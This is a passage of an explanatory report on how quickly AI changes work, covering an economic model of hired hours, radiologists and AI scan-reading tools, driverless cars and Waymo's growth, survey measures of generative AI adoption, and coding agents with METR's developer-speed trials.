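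The early loss is reasonably well established, but the later recovery isn't. The standard errors for 1998 are 6.6 and 7.2, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Esposito and Zhang call the later build-up suggestive and admit that business cycles and other shocks to particular industries could have contributed. A deep recession occurred in 1981–82. The IBM PC was only a year old in 1982, so it can't have caused the early losses, though older computers and industrial robots might have. Industries with much routine office work, which one might expect computers to hit hardest, showed no clear pattern.

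The paper also models how AI might affect hired hours, the hours that employers pay for. In the model, AI becomes 50 percent more efficient in its use of computing power, and starting a new product takes a founder less effort. Firms immediately need fewer hours for what they already sell, but they take years to find customers for more output, so hired hours fall before they recover. If the gain arrives gradually, firms can expand to absorb one saving before the next arrives. The table shows how much the pace of the gain matters.

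| Time the gain takes to spread | Deepest fall in hired hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 1.1% | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 0.2% | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 7.3 |

The sudden gain and the seven-year one both leave hours 0.3 percent above their starting level after 15 years. But if people use more of their extra income to work less, hours are still about 0.5 percent below that level in year 15.

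Esposito and Zhang think the seven-year case matches the pace of AI so far, because payroll data up to early 2026 show no break and no larger losses in industries that are more exposed to AI. They concede that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls, since a dip of a quarter of a percent is too small to detect. They also calculate that if jobs in new activities take one to three years to appear in official statistics, the same dip would look like a fall of 0.6 to 1 percent, and the statistics would overstate the damage for years.

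Both authors work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the view that AI creates work for people. More important, the model can't represent the loss of all jobs. It assumes that every task done by AI still needs a fifth of the human time it took before, for checking and correction, so a fifth of the hours would remain even if AI took over every task in an existing product. The model is useful for asking how the speed of a moderate gain affects employment, but the alarmed and the patient disagree about whether checking will always need a person.

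## Radiologists and driverless cars: two forecasts of the 2010s

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, became the standard test case for whether a machine's work will always need a person to check it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to much of today's AI and later earned a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, in which a program learns from huge numbers of examples, would outperform radiologists within five years. People who retell the story often leave out his qualification, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026): "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

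The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling at the time. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors order. The advice did have some logic. Training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists.

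Both of Hinton's deadlines have passed, and radiologists have done well. The number practising in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the decade, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The researcher Deena Mousa gave an earlier figure of $520,000, which was 48 percent above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real gain was nearer 10 percent. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

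AI products for radiology multiplied in the same years. There were 25 on the American market in 2016, and regulators approved 253 in the latest year alone, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school. But only about 30 percent of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025.

The investor Vinod Khosla went further than Hinton in June 2019, saying that any radiologist still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day" (Dworetzky 2019). Those ten years end in 2029. Hinton has since told the New York Times that his forecast had focused too narrowly on image analysis but was right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In a later conversation, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises, he admitted to underestimating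 the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years moves the date to about 2031.

### A task and a job

Reading scans is one of several tasks that make up a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking that each requested scan was the right one.

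Suppose AI did all the reading and everything else stayed the same. Each scan would need 36 percent less of a radiologist's time, but if the number of scans rose by 56 percent, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. In general, if machines take over a share r of the time each unit of output requires, output must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r) to keep the amount of human work constant. The factor is 1.56 when r is 0.36, 2 when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0.9.

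The 36 percent figure may be too low for many radiologists today. A reader commenting on Mousa's article pointed out that many now work remotely and do little except read scans. If reading is 90 percent of their work and a machine could do all the reading, no plausible growth in scans would save their jobs.

A 56 percent rise in hospital radiologists' scans is quite possible, because scans have risen by about that much before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans. Hospitals laid off no radiologists, according to Mousa. Emergency patients' X-ray results took 38 hours instead of 76, and doctors ordered scans they would once have thought too slow to be useful. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent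 between 2000 and 2008.

Case loads rose again, by 25 percent, between 2018 and early 2025. AI has made some scans faster and cheaper, but so few radiologists use it that other causes probably mattered more. Americans are getting older, and people over 65 have scans at least twice as often as others. Emergency doctors also order scans to save time and to protect themselves from lawsuits. The technologists who operate the scanners are in short supply too, with the San Francisco Bay Area alone short by 600, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

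### Narrow tools and cautious insurers

In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most products since then detect only one finding in one kind of image. For a single chest CT, a radiologist might need one model for lung nodules, another for broken ribs and a third for calcium in the arteries. About 60 percent of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, although those conditions account for a minority of scans.

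Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained elsewhere. Scanners differ, and developers usually leave blurred or ambiguous images out of their training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. The tools are getting broader, and Wu (2026) noted in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some now draft preliminary interpretations. Wu also warned that trainees still have to learn to read scans themselves, or they will not notice when the software is wrong.

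An earlier technology shows that hospitals will adopt software quickly when they are paid to. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, or breast X-rays. From 2001 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with such software, and by 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But the software did not work, and among 43 clinics researchers studied, the seven that bought it carried out 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

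Software that reads scans without a doctor is much harder to get approved than software that assists one. An assistive tool only has to match products already on the market. For software that works alone, the company must also prove that it will reject any image it can't handle, because one defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices. IDx-DR, one of the few such products to pass, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with that damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor.

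Insurers are more cautious still. Diagnostic errors cause about a third of malpractice payouts in American medicine, and many policies now cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed. The insurer Berkley sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR addressed this by promising to cover the damages itself if a clinic follows the instructions. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as does Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

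### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening in Sweden is the clearest case of a tool that was good enough years before doctors could rely on it. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without it, two radiologists read every mammogram. With it, software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest ones while one read the rest. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent rarer in the AI group, though that difference could be chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

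The researchers enrolled the first women in 2021, so the software could already do this almost five years before the final results came out. Much of the delay came from proving that it worked, since the researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening to see which cancers the software had missed. The proof was worth having, because the software of 1998 had also looked good in early tests.

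At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it did not test AI without radiologists. Much of the saving came from dropping the second reader, and American clinics normally use only one. Even if hospitals could cut reading time by 44 percent on every kind of scan, they would save only about 16 percent of a radiologist's working time, because reading is 36 percent of it.

### Is radiology a special case?

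Critics say that radiology tells us little about other jobs because the law protects radiologists by requiring a doctor's signature and limiting training places, which keeps newcomers out. Even if AI had reduced the need for radiologists, hospitals might still employ just as many, since there were too few to begin with.

If hospitals needed less of radiologists' time, the limit on training places could keep the fall in demand from showing in the employment figures, but vacancies would become scarce and pay would stagnate. Instead, vacancies reached record levels and pay rose faster than prices. So the limit does not explain why radiologists have prospered, though it helps explain why the shortage has lasted.

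The signature rule is harder to dismiss, but if it were the only barrier, hospitals would have bought software to read scans and had each radiologist sign off on many more of them. They have not done so on a large scale, partly because the tools don't save much time. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and is optimistic about AI, told Issue Number One that AI adds work because doctors have to check its output and decide what to do about false alarms. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, only 46 percent of radiologists said AI's overall accuracy met their expectations.

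Yet the rule may also slow the technology down. Companies have little reason to build a general reader that works without a doctor if hospitals can't insure it or bill for it. Gans compared radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, whose survival shows miners that the air is safe. The comparison holds only if radiologists face the same conditions as other workers, but they have legal protections that most workers, including programmers and call-centre workers, lack. Their experience is good evidence that automating a task need not eliminate a job, but weak evidence about how fast AI will spread through work that doesn't require a licence.

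### What companies promised about driverless cars

Moriarity thinks that AI in health care is about where self-driving cars were in 2010, when each car needed more people than an ordinary one. Soon after 2010, carmakers and technology companies began to give dates for the arrival of driverless cars.

| Year | Who | Forecast or plan | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Public driverless rides began in one city in 2020 |
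| 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Nissan sold only driver-assistance systems |
| 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford's partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis in dense cities | 2019 | Its company Cruise opened to the public in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
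| 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's project | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars in late 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None that year |

These forecasts were partly sales pitches, since the companies wanted to attract investors and engineers. But the companies also spent billions of dollars trying to meet the dates, so they probably believed much of what they said.

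Their main mistake was to judge the cars by ordinary driving. A human driver has a crash serious enough to report to the police about once every 246,000 miles. A car that drove perfectly for 10,000 miles at a time would impress passengers, yet it would crash about 25 times as often as a person. The situations it still couldn't handle would be rare ones, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a van. Engineers may never have tested a particular one, but a large fleet encounters at least one of them every day.

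Google reported in August 2012 that its cars had driven more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. That is only slightly farther than human drivers travel, on average, between police-reportable crashes, and Google's staff sat in the cars ready to take over. So when Brin gave the five-year forecast the following month, nobody could tell from this record whether the cars drove as safely as people.

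A rare situation led General Motors to give up on robotaxis. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car struck them, stopped, and then dragged them along the road as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit, and GM ended the effort 14 months later.

### Waymo since 2020

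Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and the company that grew out of it, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.

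Waymo grew slowly at first, then very fast. Its customers took 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Crosses 500,000 Weekly Paid Rides Across 10 U.S. Cities* (2026). By late October Waymo operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

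Growth has slowed since the spring. In November the investment-research site Sacra still put the total at more than 500,000 trips a week, half of Waymo's target for the end of the year. That round figure could hide some growth, but California publishes exact counts. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than at the April peak. If Waymo's total grew by 50 percent a year, it would reach a million rides a week in the middle of 2028.

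Waymo hopes to expand faster by buying cars. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the fleet size Waymo had planned for about 2022. But California's figures suggest that Waymo isn't limited by a shortage of cars there. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of its miles in the state had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. The 2018 plan assumed 50 trips a day for each car, but the average in November 2026 was about 18.

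The service also loses money. Waymo belongs to a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes several smaller businesses and lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. It also still needs remote workers, who helped a stopped car about 4 times for every 100 rides in California, or roughly once every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the remote workers' workload grows with the number of miles driven.

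Driverless car services also have to wait for permission. California's regulator approved service across 18 counties only in August 2026, and Waymo launches more slowly in places with no rules for driverless cars, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*.

### Are the cars good enough?

Waymo's safety record is strong. The IIHS study compared its driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent through chance alone. The rate was 76 percent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent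 lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the study. Waymo did not use freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22 percent of the crashes that human drivers report. Its cars also often run empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The empty cars matter for the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found, and for Waymo's own figure of 82 percent over 271 million miles, which Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported in September. They matter much less for the count of all police-reportable crashes.

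Deaths are so rare that they take even longer to measure. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Even a fleet that never killed anyone would have to drive about 250 million miles before statisticians could be confident that it had a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo did not reach that distance until 2026.

Parts of the technology are still unfinished. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Federal regulators have looked into incidents involving school buses. Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has prepared, and no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere in all conditions.

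Trucks are further behind. Aurora, an American company, planned to haul freight without drivers by the end of 2023 but made its first such trips, between Dallas and Houston, in spring 2025. Freeways have no pedestrians and few junctions, but a loaded truck needs much more distance to stop than a car, so its sensors have to detect hazards from further away.

### Telling a lag from an unfinished technology

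In 2026 people still did most of the work in both radiology and driving. In the four cities that IIHS studied, human drivers covered about 4,400 miles for every mile that Waymo's cars drove. The delays had different causes, so such shares alone are not enough to call both cases slow adoption.

One way to tell slow adoption from missing capability is to look at a user who wants the technology, can pay for it and has permission to use it. Google was such a user from the start. It had the money and no taxi business to protect, and Arizona placed few restrictions on it. It still took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public, so most of the delay before 2020 came from missing capability. After 2020 the causes are mixed, because the company was adding cities and driving miles to prove that the cars were safe while also improving the software. Since 2024, permits, money and fleet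 organisation have probably held Waymo back more than how well the cars drive, though the freeway pause shows that the driving still matters.

The Swedish clinics were the most eager users in radiology, and the software worked for them in 2021. The delay since then has been a true diffusion lag, caused by a long trial and the time health services need to change their procedures. That explanation holds for mammography, which has standard images and one main question. For most other scans, the tools were narrower and less reliable than their test scores suggested, and doctors who declined to use them were often right. Patel's argument that a lag can hide a missing capability fits those scans well.

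It also matters how much of the job the machine can do. Driving is nearly all of a taxi driver's work, so a car that can drive itself replaces the driver on every trip it makes. Once Waymo's cars could do this, its rides grew tenfold in less than two years. A forecaster who extended the previous decade's trend would have missed this growth. In radiology, a model that passes its tests replaces less than a third of the job, and an increase in scans can easily absorb the time it saves.

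If Hinton's revised date of about 2031 is right, the evidence will come from insurers as well as laboratories. The sign to look for is an insurer selling malpractice cover for a whole range of scans that no doctor has read.

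## Generative AI at work since 2022

Generative AI reached workers much faster than driverless cars reached passengers, because a chatbot needs no permit and anyone with a phone can try one. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed a national sample of working-age Americans about their use of it every quarter since August 2024. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of employed adults who use it for their jobs rose from 33 percent in the first survey to 45 percent in May 2026.

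The share then fell to 40.5 percent in August 2026, according to the newest results from the same survey, published in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Each survey reaches about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop of almost five points. The season probably isn't the cause either, since use had risen the previous summer. A change in who answered might explain the drop. An earlier apparent slump didn't last. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census Bureau data that seemed to show large companies retreating from AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart and found that their use had climbed steadily from February to October 2026.

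### Why published rates run from 18 to almost 90 percent

The lowest of the well-known figures comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes was 3.7 percent in September 2023 and about 10 percent two years later. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

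That 18 percent counts a two-person bakery as heavily as a hospital chain. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted firms by their number of employees, the rate rose to 32 percent. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers instead of firms and found a higher rate still, 41 percent in November 2025. Some people use AI without their employer knowing, and some employers don't think occasional use is worth reporting. The Atlanta Fed got 78 percent in a survey of executives, according to TechInformed, because it counted everyone at a firm that has adopted AI, including people who never use it. If 78 percent of workers are at such firms and 41 percent use AI, roughly half the people at adopting firms use it.

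McKinsey's figure of almost 90 percent comes from a survey that asked 1,719 people in 97 countries whether their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Of the respondents, 36 percent worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. A company with 50,000 employees counts as an adopter even if only its marketing department regularly uses AI.

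Payment records don't depend on what people remember or admit. Ramp, an American company that handles business payments, found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presented this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's data covers only its own customers. It also misses firms whose staff use free versions.

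Surveys of workers also give different results. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026), while Bick and colleagues found 41 percent a month later. In February 2026 Gallup found that 50 percent of employees used AI at all, but only 13 percent used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which compares such surveys, noted that one series showed use at work falling while Gallup's and Bick and colleagues' were still rising. Bick and colleagues survey people recruited online, who may be quicker than average to try a chatbot. But the study's estimates of ChatGPT use closely match those from a survey that picked home addresses at random.

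AI companies have exact records of their own users, but those records can't give an adoption rate because they exclude people who don't use the product. They are also hard to match to jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that OpenAI's classification put more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages under editing written documents, a task that appears in the official job descriptions of only 2.4 percent of workers. Lawyers and scientists often edit as part of drafting a contract or writing up research, but a program can't identify that larger task from the chat alone.

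The reworded Census series is probably the best guide to change over time, since the question has stayed the same since November 2025 and the sample is very large. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. On the S-curve, that is a speed k of about 0.5, more than three times that of electric motors. Adoption was also slightly faster than businesses had planned. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of firms surveyed up to early May expected to be using AI within six months. In 2023, by contrast, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent, TechInformed reported.

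### The same number of years after launch

Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their question about generative AI on one that government surveys asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, so the results can be compared. They count from each technology's first mass-market product, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years after launch, 25 percent of workers used a computer at work and 41 percent used generative AI. Computer use took twelve years to reach 46 percent, while generative AI use reached 45 percent in three and a half.

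Generative AI also spread faster than the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that 45 percent of working-age adults used it at home or at work two years after ChatGPT's launch. About a fifth of adults used the internet two years after it opened to commerce in 1995. The ranking is the same if we count from GPT-2 in 2019, as Esposito and Zhang did. Generative AI then took about seven years to reach 45 percent of workers, still well under twelve years.

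Most of generative AI's lead over the PC dates from the first two years, though. A third of workers took up generative AI in the 21 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the share rose by only 12 percentage points in the next 21 months. Between August 2024 and May 2026 the speed k was about 0.29, or about 0.16 if we use the lower figure for August 2026. For computers, k was 0.10 between 1984 and 1993.

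The comparison also equates two different commitments. To use a PC at work in 1984, somebody had to buy a machine that cost thousands of dollars, and the employer usually had a job for it before paying. Generative AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, and most chatbots have a free version. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email once a month counts as a user, as did a clerk in 1984 who spent all day at a terminal. Employers still have to spend money and managers' time on complementary investments such as reorganising departments, and the need for such investments held back the gains from computers.

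Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

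### From adoption to hours saved

Estimating the hours AI saves across the economy requires the share of workers who use it, the share of their hours in which they use it, and the time it saves per hour of use. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. They used it in 6.3 percent of all work hours, and the time it saved equaled 2.2 percent of all work hours.

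Dividing 6.3 by 39.2 gives 16 percent, so users worked with AI for about 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week, if they work about as long as everyone else. Dividing 2.2 by 6.3 gives roughly 35 percent, or about 20 minutes saved for each hour of use. Putting the three together:

0.392 × 0.16 × 0.35 ≈ 0.022

The time saved is about 52 minutes a week for the average worker. The headline adoption rate in the same quarter was 45 percent, twenty times the share of hours saved.

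If people put all the saved time into extra work, labour productivity would be about 2 percent higher than without AI. But they were already saving 1.8 percent of their hours a year earlier, so AI would have added only 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth over that year, and less if they spent some of the saved time on longer breaks.

The 20-minute figure is the weak point because it rests on people's own guesses. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the survey asks users how many extra hours they would have needed without AI, and the highest answer on offer is "more than 4". That could hide very large savings by a few people, and a second survey suggests that it does. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues' *AI and Time at Work* (2026) surveyed some 20,000 American workers that summer. A third said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9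 percent said at least eight hours. Even counting only the minimum for each answer, the average worker saved 58 minutes a week, slightly more than Bick and colleagues' full estimate. The 9 percent accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

Almost all the growth in AI-assisted hours since late 2024 came from new users. At the end of that year, 27 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week and it assisted about 4.1 percent of all work hours, so users spent about 15 percent of their working time with it, compared with 16 percent in 2026. The time saved per hour of use did not rise, though the models had improved greatly. Later users may be less skilled with the tools or have less suitable work, and the cap on answers hides some of the gains. Still, these figures are some evidence against the view that better models quickly lead to better results at work.

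If every American worker used AI as current users do, it would save about 5.5 percent of work hours. Larger savings would require that people use it for much more of their work, or that models save far more than 20 minutes an hour.

### Who uses it

Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's chart of the Census data, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, against 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Use is higher in information, professional services, education and finance than in farming, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Although health insurers have been cautious, the rate in health care was 27.6 percent in early October, a little above the national rate.

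The differences between countries are larger still. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. The share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to 5 percent in Romania. Firms in both countries can buy the same models, so the gap must come from income, skills, firm size and the mix of industries rather than from what the models can do.

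Workers' use of generative AI only partly follows their occupation's exposure to it. Bick and colleagues pooled answers from nearly 14,000 workers and compared each occupation's use with the level expected from its exposure.

| Occupation | Use generative AI at work | Expected from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85% | 57% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
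| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% |
| Receptionists | 8% | 54% |

People who decide for themselves how to do their work use AI more than expected, while those who follow fixed procedures or handle confidential records use it less. Some rows of the table are less reliable, because it can include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and construction workers who fill in online surveys for a couple of dollars may not be typical of their occupation.

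The bottom rows also show a limit of surveying workers. A company can put a chatbot on its phone line and hire fewer receptionists, and the remaining receptionists would truthfully answer that they don't use AI. Low use by the people in a job is therefore no evidence that the job is safe.

### Same task, different worker

Even for the tasks best suited to AI, many workers do not use it. In Bick and colleagues' data, the highest rate of use for any task is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a rate above half. Differences between tasks explain about 11 percent of the variation in whether workers use AI for them. Adding differences between individual workers raises that to 44 percent, although age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase.

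This counts against the idea that missing capability is the main thing slowing adoption, since colleagues doing the same task mostly have access to the same models. But "analyse data" covers both a shop's weekly sales and a hospital's confidential records, and one employer may forbid AI tools that another pays for. Training seems to help. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of AI users whose employer had formally trained them said they saved at least an hour a week, against 67 percent of the rest, though employers may train the people with the most to gain.

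Experience probably matters as well. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per job. Keen people start earlier, so some of that gap reflects enthusiasm. But Bick and colleagues also found that people were more likely to use AI for a given task, and to use it at home, if their other tasks were ones where AI use is common. If people learn from experience in this way, their use will gradually deepen even without better models.

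Some obstacles to adoption are much smaller than a lack of skill and can be removed within days. Few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models, partly because users had to pick them from a menu of confusing names and those on the free plan had little access. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which automatically determined when to think for longer. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that within days the share of free users getting such answers rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of paying subscribers from 7 to 24 percent.

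Heavier AI use may now be spreading outside work first. Edelman reported in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. Between May and August, the share of work hours in which Americans used AI fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent.

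## Software development, where AI has spread fastest

Most workers who use AI use it for a small part of their week. Software developers are the exception, and their use of AI is the strongest evidence against long delays in adoption. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent in which a language model reads a project's files, changes the code, runs it and tries again if it fails. A year later Claude Code wrote about 4 percent of the commits, or saved changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. By then METR was having trouble recruiting developers for a study that paid $50 an hour, because many refused to do half of their work without AI.

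Programming was well suited to AI from the start. Code is text, so a model can write all of it. Developers also check their work with tests, short programs that run code and compare the result with the right answer. A test often takes seconds, so an agent can find many of its own mistakes before a person looks at the work. In the Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, that kind of feedback took two years. Tests also speed up training, since a company can give a model huge numbers of problems and reward it for the ones it solves.

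Developers could also fix the tools themselves. If an agent can't read a company's error reports, a developer can write the missing connection in an afternoon, while a nurse with a similar problem has to wait for the supplier. Nobody needs a licence to write code, and a team can usually undo a bad change in minutes. Much of the complementary investment already existed, because programmers had long kept their files, tests and records of past changes in a form software could use.

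### How much faster are developers?

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects (programs whose code anyone may read and change). METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

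That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI might have made no difference.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight take nine hours each and two take two hours each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a speed-up of 1.32 times. If the developer holds back the two tasks where AI helps most, METR measures a cut from 80 hours to 72, a speed-up of only 1.11 times. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which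 made it hard to tell how long each task took.

A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raised the overall speed-up from 6 percent to 20 percent by deliberately choosing values that favour AI. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted. AI capability also jumped during the experiment. Willison, a developer who writes about these tools, called the models of late 2025 "an inflection point" after which many harder coding problems became solvable.

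Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In internal surveys, their average estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months.

| Evidence | Period | Speed with AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | February–June 2025 | 0.84 |
| METR's second experiment, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 |
| METR's second experiment, original developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 |
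| Anthropic staff's own estimate | Autumn 2025 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate | April 2026 | 4 |

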